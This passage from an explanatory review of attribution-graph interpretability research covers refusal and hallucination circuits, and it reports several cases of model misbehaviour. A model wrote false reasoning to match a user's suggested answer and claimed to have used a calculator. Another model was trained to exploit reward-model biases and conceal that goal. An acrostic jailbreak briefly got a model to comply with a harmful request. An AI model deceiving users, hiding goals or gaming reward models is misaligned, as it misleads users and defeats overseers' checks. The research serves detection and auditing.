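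In the graph, features for the two chemicals lead to features for the danger of mixing them. These activate a "harmful request" group, which activates features for refusing and then for saying "I". The graph also contains features for warning the user, but the refusal features inhibit them. To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues pushed groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activation:

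- Suppressing the danger features weakened the refusal features too, and the model wrote the advertisement. It still added a warning at the end, because the intervention did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own response.
- Suppressing the "harmful request" features stopped the refusal, but the model wrote a public safety notice instead of an advertisement.
- Suppressing the features that respond to the human–assistant format replaced the refusal with an immediate warning.

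Here each intervention produced a different response that fits the graph. This is much better evidence than the removal of an answer, which almost any large disturbance can cause, as the tests with random features showed.

The researchers built graphs for 200 harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence across them. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. Their decoder vectors form several loose clusters, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no signal. Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in software, feed into general "harmful request" features. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features, so the model probably forms the general ones during later training.

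Averaging influence across prompts can give a low rank to a feature behind a rare danger. A feature with an influence of 0.5 on two of the 200 prompts and none on the others averages 0.005. A feature with an influence of 0.05 on every prompt averages ten times as much, even if the first feature determines the output on both of its prompts. Ranking features by their highest influence on any prompt would place the first feature higher, but it would also raise features that matter only by accident on a single prompt.

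*CRaFT* (2026) found that, in a model with about one billion parameters, ranking features by influence identified refusal features with more causal effect than ranking them by activation did.

### False answers

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologizes and says it has no record of such a person. The graphs suggest that declining is the default because features that are active in any conversation with an assistant activate "can't answer" features. An unfamiliar name activates these further. For Jordan, "known answer" features inhibit both the "can't answer" and the "unknown name" features.

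Lindsey and colleagues tested each group, with strengths given here as multiples of normal activation. The answer "I" is the start of a refusal:

| Prompt | Intervention | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5 | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20 | "Chess" 88%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" 99.9% |
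| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20 | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20 | "Basketball" 99% |

Most of these results support the graph, but the last one doesn't. If unfamiliar names activate the "can't answer" features, strongly activating "unknown name" should have produced a refusal, and it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism, both because of this result and because they needed high intervention strengths.

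The same features help explain a real error. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model refuse.

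The researchers also caused such an error deliberately. The model normally declines to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. When the researchers raised the "known answer" features to 5 times their normal activation, the model still named no title. At 15 times, it invented a book called "The Batson Principle".

In another case, the model's written reasoning was false. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate the cosine of 23,423. When a problem required it to multiply this cosine by 5 and the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that leads to 4. The graph has paths to 0.8 from the suggested 4 and from the 5, and suppressing either group of features moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's reasoning changed to match it.

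Without a suggestion, the model made up a value and claimed to have used a calculator. Its graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that the graph is incomplete, so this doesn't prove there was none.

### A hidden goal

A reward model scores a language model's responses during training. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They also penalized it for mentioning these biases, so it did not reveal this goal when asked.

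Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents the biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts in a chat format, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. They suppressed this feature and several related ones in three cases:

- After writing a one-line poem, the model often added a rhyme about the task itself. Suppression cut the probability of this rhyme from about 48% to 12%.
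- After listing law schools, the model told the user to call 911 in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.
- For the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppression changed the answer to "vegetables".

The chocolate case is the most informative about ranking because suppressing the bias features changed the output, even though they supported the answer much more weakly than ordinary recipe features did. A feature with little influence can decide the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. However, the suppression pushed the features below zero, which may have had a larger effect than removing them.

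The study is weaker evidence that the ranking can uncover a goal nobody suspects, because the researchers already knew the goal and had identified the bias features before checking their role in the graphs.

### Use in model audits

Anthropic used attribution graphs, among other interpretability methods, in its alignment assessment of the commercial model Claude Opus 4.6. The *System Card* (2026) describes this interpretability work as an experiment with practical tools for investigating behavior. The assessment also draws on automated audits of thousands of transcripts, reviews of training data, pilot use, and tests of sabotage and reward hacking.

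The graphs are better suited to explaining a behavior that another test has found than to showing that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that the graphs had a significant chance of missing the safety-relevant computation. Finding no problem would therefore be only "a very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous".

### Error nodes on unusual prompts

The score can rank only what the graph contains. In one test by Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Refusal features were active at the start of the assistant's turn, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them, because almost all nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes.

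An error node can have a high score, but the backward walk stops there, so earlier features that contributed to the error get no credit for it. The ranking then covers only the part of the refusal that the transcoder reconstructed.

Ameisen and colleagues did not find these errors surprising, since the prompt is very different from typical text. But people who try to get around a model's safety training often use unusual text, so the graphs may be least complete on the prompts that matter most for safety. A researcher could at least detect the problem from a low replacement score.

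### Inactive features

An ordinary graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the output. On the Jordan prompt, some of the "can't answer" features are inactive because the "known answer" features suppress them. This suppression is an important reason why the model answers at all.

Adding inactive features by hand doesn't fix the ranking. Their total influence on the logit is zero because their activation is zero, and the ranking doesn't count the influence other features have by suppressing them. If a model complied with a harmful request because something had suppressed its refusal features, a ranking computed from the first word of the answer would miss that cause.

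The solution is to start the calculation from the inactive feature instead of the logit. The feature's pre-activation is still a sum of signed edges, and the largest negative edges show what suppresses it. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt.

A researcher first has to find the right feature among tens of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues did this by comparing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, and examining the features active on at least one of them. This method requires a good comparison prompt. They also suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on, which requires many runs of the model.

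### Attention patterns

In other cases, the output depends mainly on which token the model attends to. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why the model attended to that token.

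The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. A feature for tokens that follow "(b)" leads to the answer "B", but the graph does not explain why the model chose B over the other options, which is the interesting part of the computation. In the cosine example, the graph shows that the model used the suggested answer but not why it attended to it.

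Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by breaking down a head's attention scores, the numbers that the head converts into its attention pattern. If x is the residual stream at the position that attends (the query) and y is the stream at the position it attends to (the key), then

attention score = xᵀ W_QK y

where W_QK is a matrix of the head's weights. Writing x and y as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs, each with one query feature and one key feature, plus terms for biases and errors. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 such pairs.

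For the multiple-choice question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features at option B and adding them at the other options, and report that the results support the mechanism.

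In the "Sally" example, some heads attend to names in general and to the name of an aunt or uncle in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so other heads probably compensate when some stop attending to "Sally".

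The method fills in much of what the original graphs lack, but it doesn't extend the ranking to features that only direct attention. Its feature pairs explain the attention behind an edge without adding paths to the output, so the sum still leaves out these features' influence. The method also explains each position's attention score separately, although the final pattern depends on how the scores compare across positions. Finding the features that keep a head from attending elsewhere still requires manual inspection.

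Two newer projects also study attention directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) attributes attention scores to features and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating individual attention heads.

### One token at a time

Total influence measures a component's effect on the next token at a single position. This works for a refusal that begins with "I", but many safety-relevant behaviors develop over a longer response.

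Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to answer a request it would normally refuse. The user hid the dangerous word in the first letters of the words in a phrase. The model put the word together and began to comply, then refused in the next sentence. Just after the opening words of its answer, the probability of a refusal starting with "I" was about 5%. Slightly later, the model backed out in about 30% of completions. Grammar and consistency kept the answer going until the sentence or clause ended. No single token marks the decision to comply, and each position has its own graph and ranking.

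In the hidden-goal cases, the researchers could pick a token to trace from because they had already noticed the behavior. They traced the rhyme from its first word, "And", and the advice about 911 from the first word of the paragraph in which the model abruptly changed the subject. A misleading report may have no such starting point, because every word in it can be an ordinary continuation of the one before.

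Small effects can also add up across a response. Suppose a feature raises the log-probability of each token in a misleading 50-token report by 0.1, and each token's logit has a gross input of about 50. The feature's share of that input is about 0.002, so an 80% threshold would probably remove it from all 50 graphs. But log-probabilities add across tokens, so the feature raises the log-probability of the whole report by 5, which makes the report about 150 times as likely.

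One response is to combine graphs from several positions. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning, builds a compact graph for each sentence, and uses these graphs to detect reasoning that doesn't match the internal computation. The result depends on both the tokens the method selects and the features it keeps.

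### Influence statistics as a sign of reasoning errors

The distribution of influence scores can be useful even when no single feature stands out. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used this distribution to detect errors in the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They built an attribution graph for each reasoning step, pruned it by influence, and trained a classifier to predict from the graph's statistics whether the step was correct. These statistics included the mean, maximum and spread of the features' influence scores and activations, the number of features in each layer, and the density of the graph.

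The table compares the classifier with the best alternative method on each task. AUROC is the probability, in percent, that a method rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50. GSM8K is a set of math word problems. The last column gives the share of correct steps the classifier flags if it has to catch 95% of the errors:

| Task | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best alternative | Correct steps flagged |
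|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss, but the classifier raises far too many false alarms for routine use. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps are wrong. Among 100,000 such steps, catching 190 of the 200 errors would mean flagging about 79,000 correct ones. Zhao and colleagues also think the method requires too much computation to serve as a practical checker.

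On arithmetic, removing the influence and activation statistics lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 88.3, more than removing either of the other two groups did. These statistics were removed together, so the test doesn't show how much the influence scores contribute on their own.

The signs of an error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on GSM8K, below the best alternative, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.8 on Boolean logic, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy, with 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on GSM8K. A deception detector would therefore probably need training examples of the kind of deception it is meant to find, and these are much harder to label than arithmetic.

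In one case, the classifier helped locate a cause of an error. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model reached the correct answer, 147. They identified the feature by its high activation, so this success is not evidence for ranking by influence.

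### Direct attribution in reward models

Reward models matter for safety because a language model can learn their mistakes during training. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tests whether direct attribution identifies the components that matter in two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 64 components, counting each layer's attention and MLP separately.

Nadaf compared two measures of a component's influence on the reward for a response. Direct attribution is the amount the component adds directly to the reward. Activation patching replaces the component's activations on the better of two responses with its activations on the worse one and measures the change in reward. For the safety comparisons, the Spearman correlation between the sizes of the two measures was −0.067 in Skywork and +0.075 in ArmoRM. Direct attribution was therefore practically useless for predicting the size of patching's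 effects, though each figure comes from a single pair of responses.

In a helpfulness comparison in Skywork, the last layer's MLP made the largest direct contribution to the reward, 5.6 units, but patching the first layer's MLP had the largest effect, 30.3 units. This suggests that early layers act mostly through later ones, an indirect effect that direct attribution does not measure.

Total influence does count such indirect effects, so Nadaf's result doesn't apply to it. The attribution also includes only what a component adds at the final token, whereas patching changes the component at every token, which gives early layers more opportunity to affect the reward. A test of total influence on reward models would have to sum the paths from all positions and use many pairs of responses per comparison instead of one.
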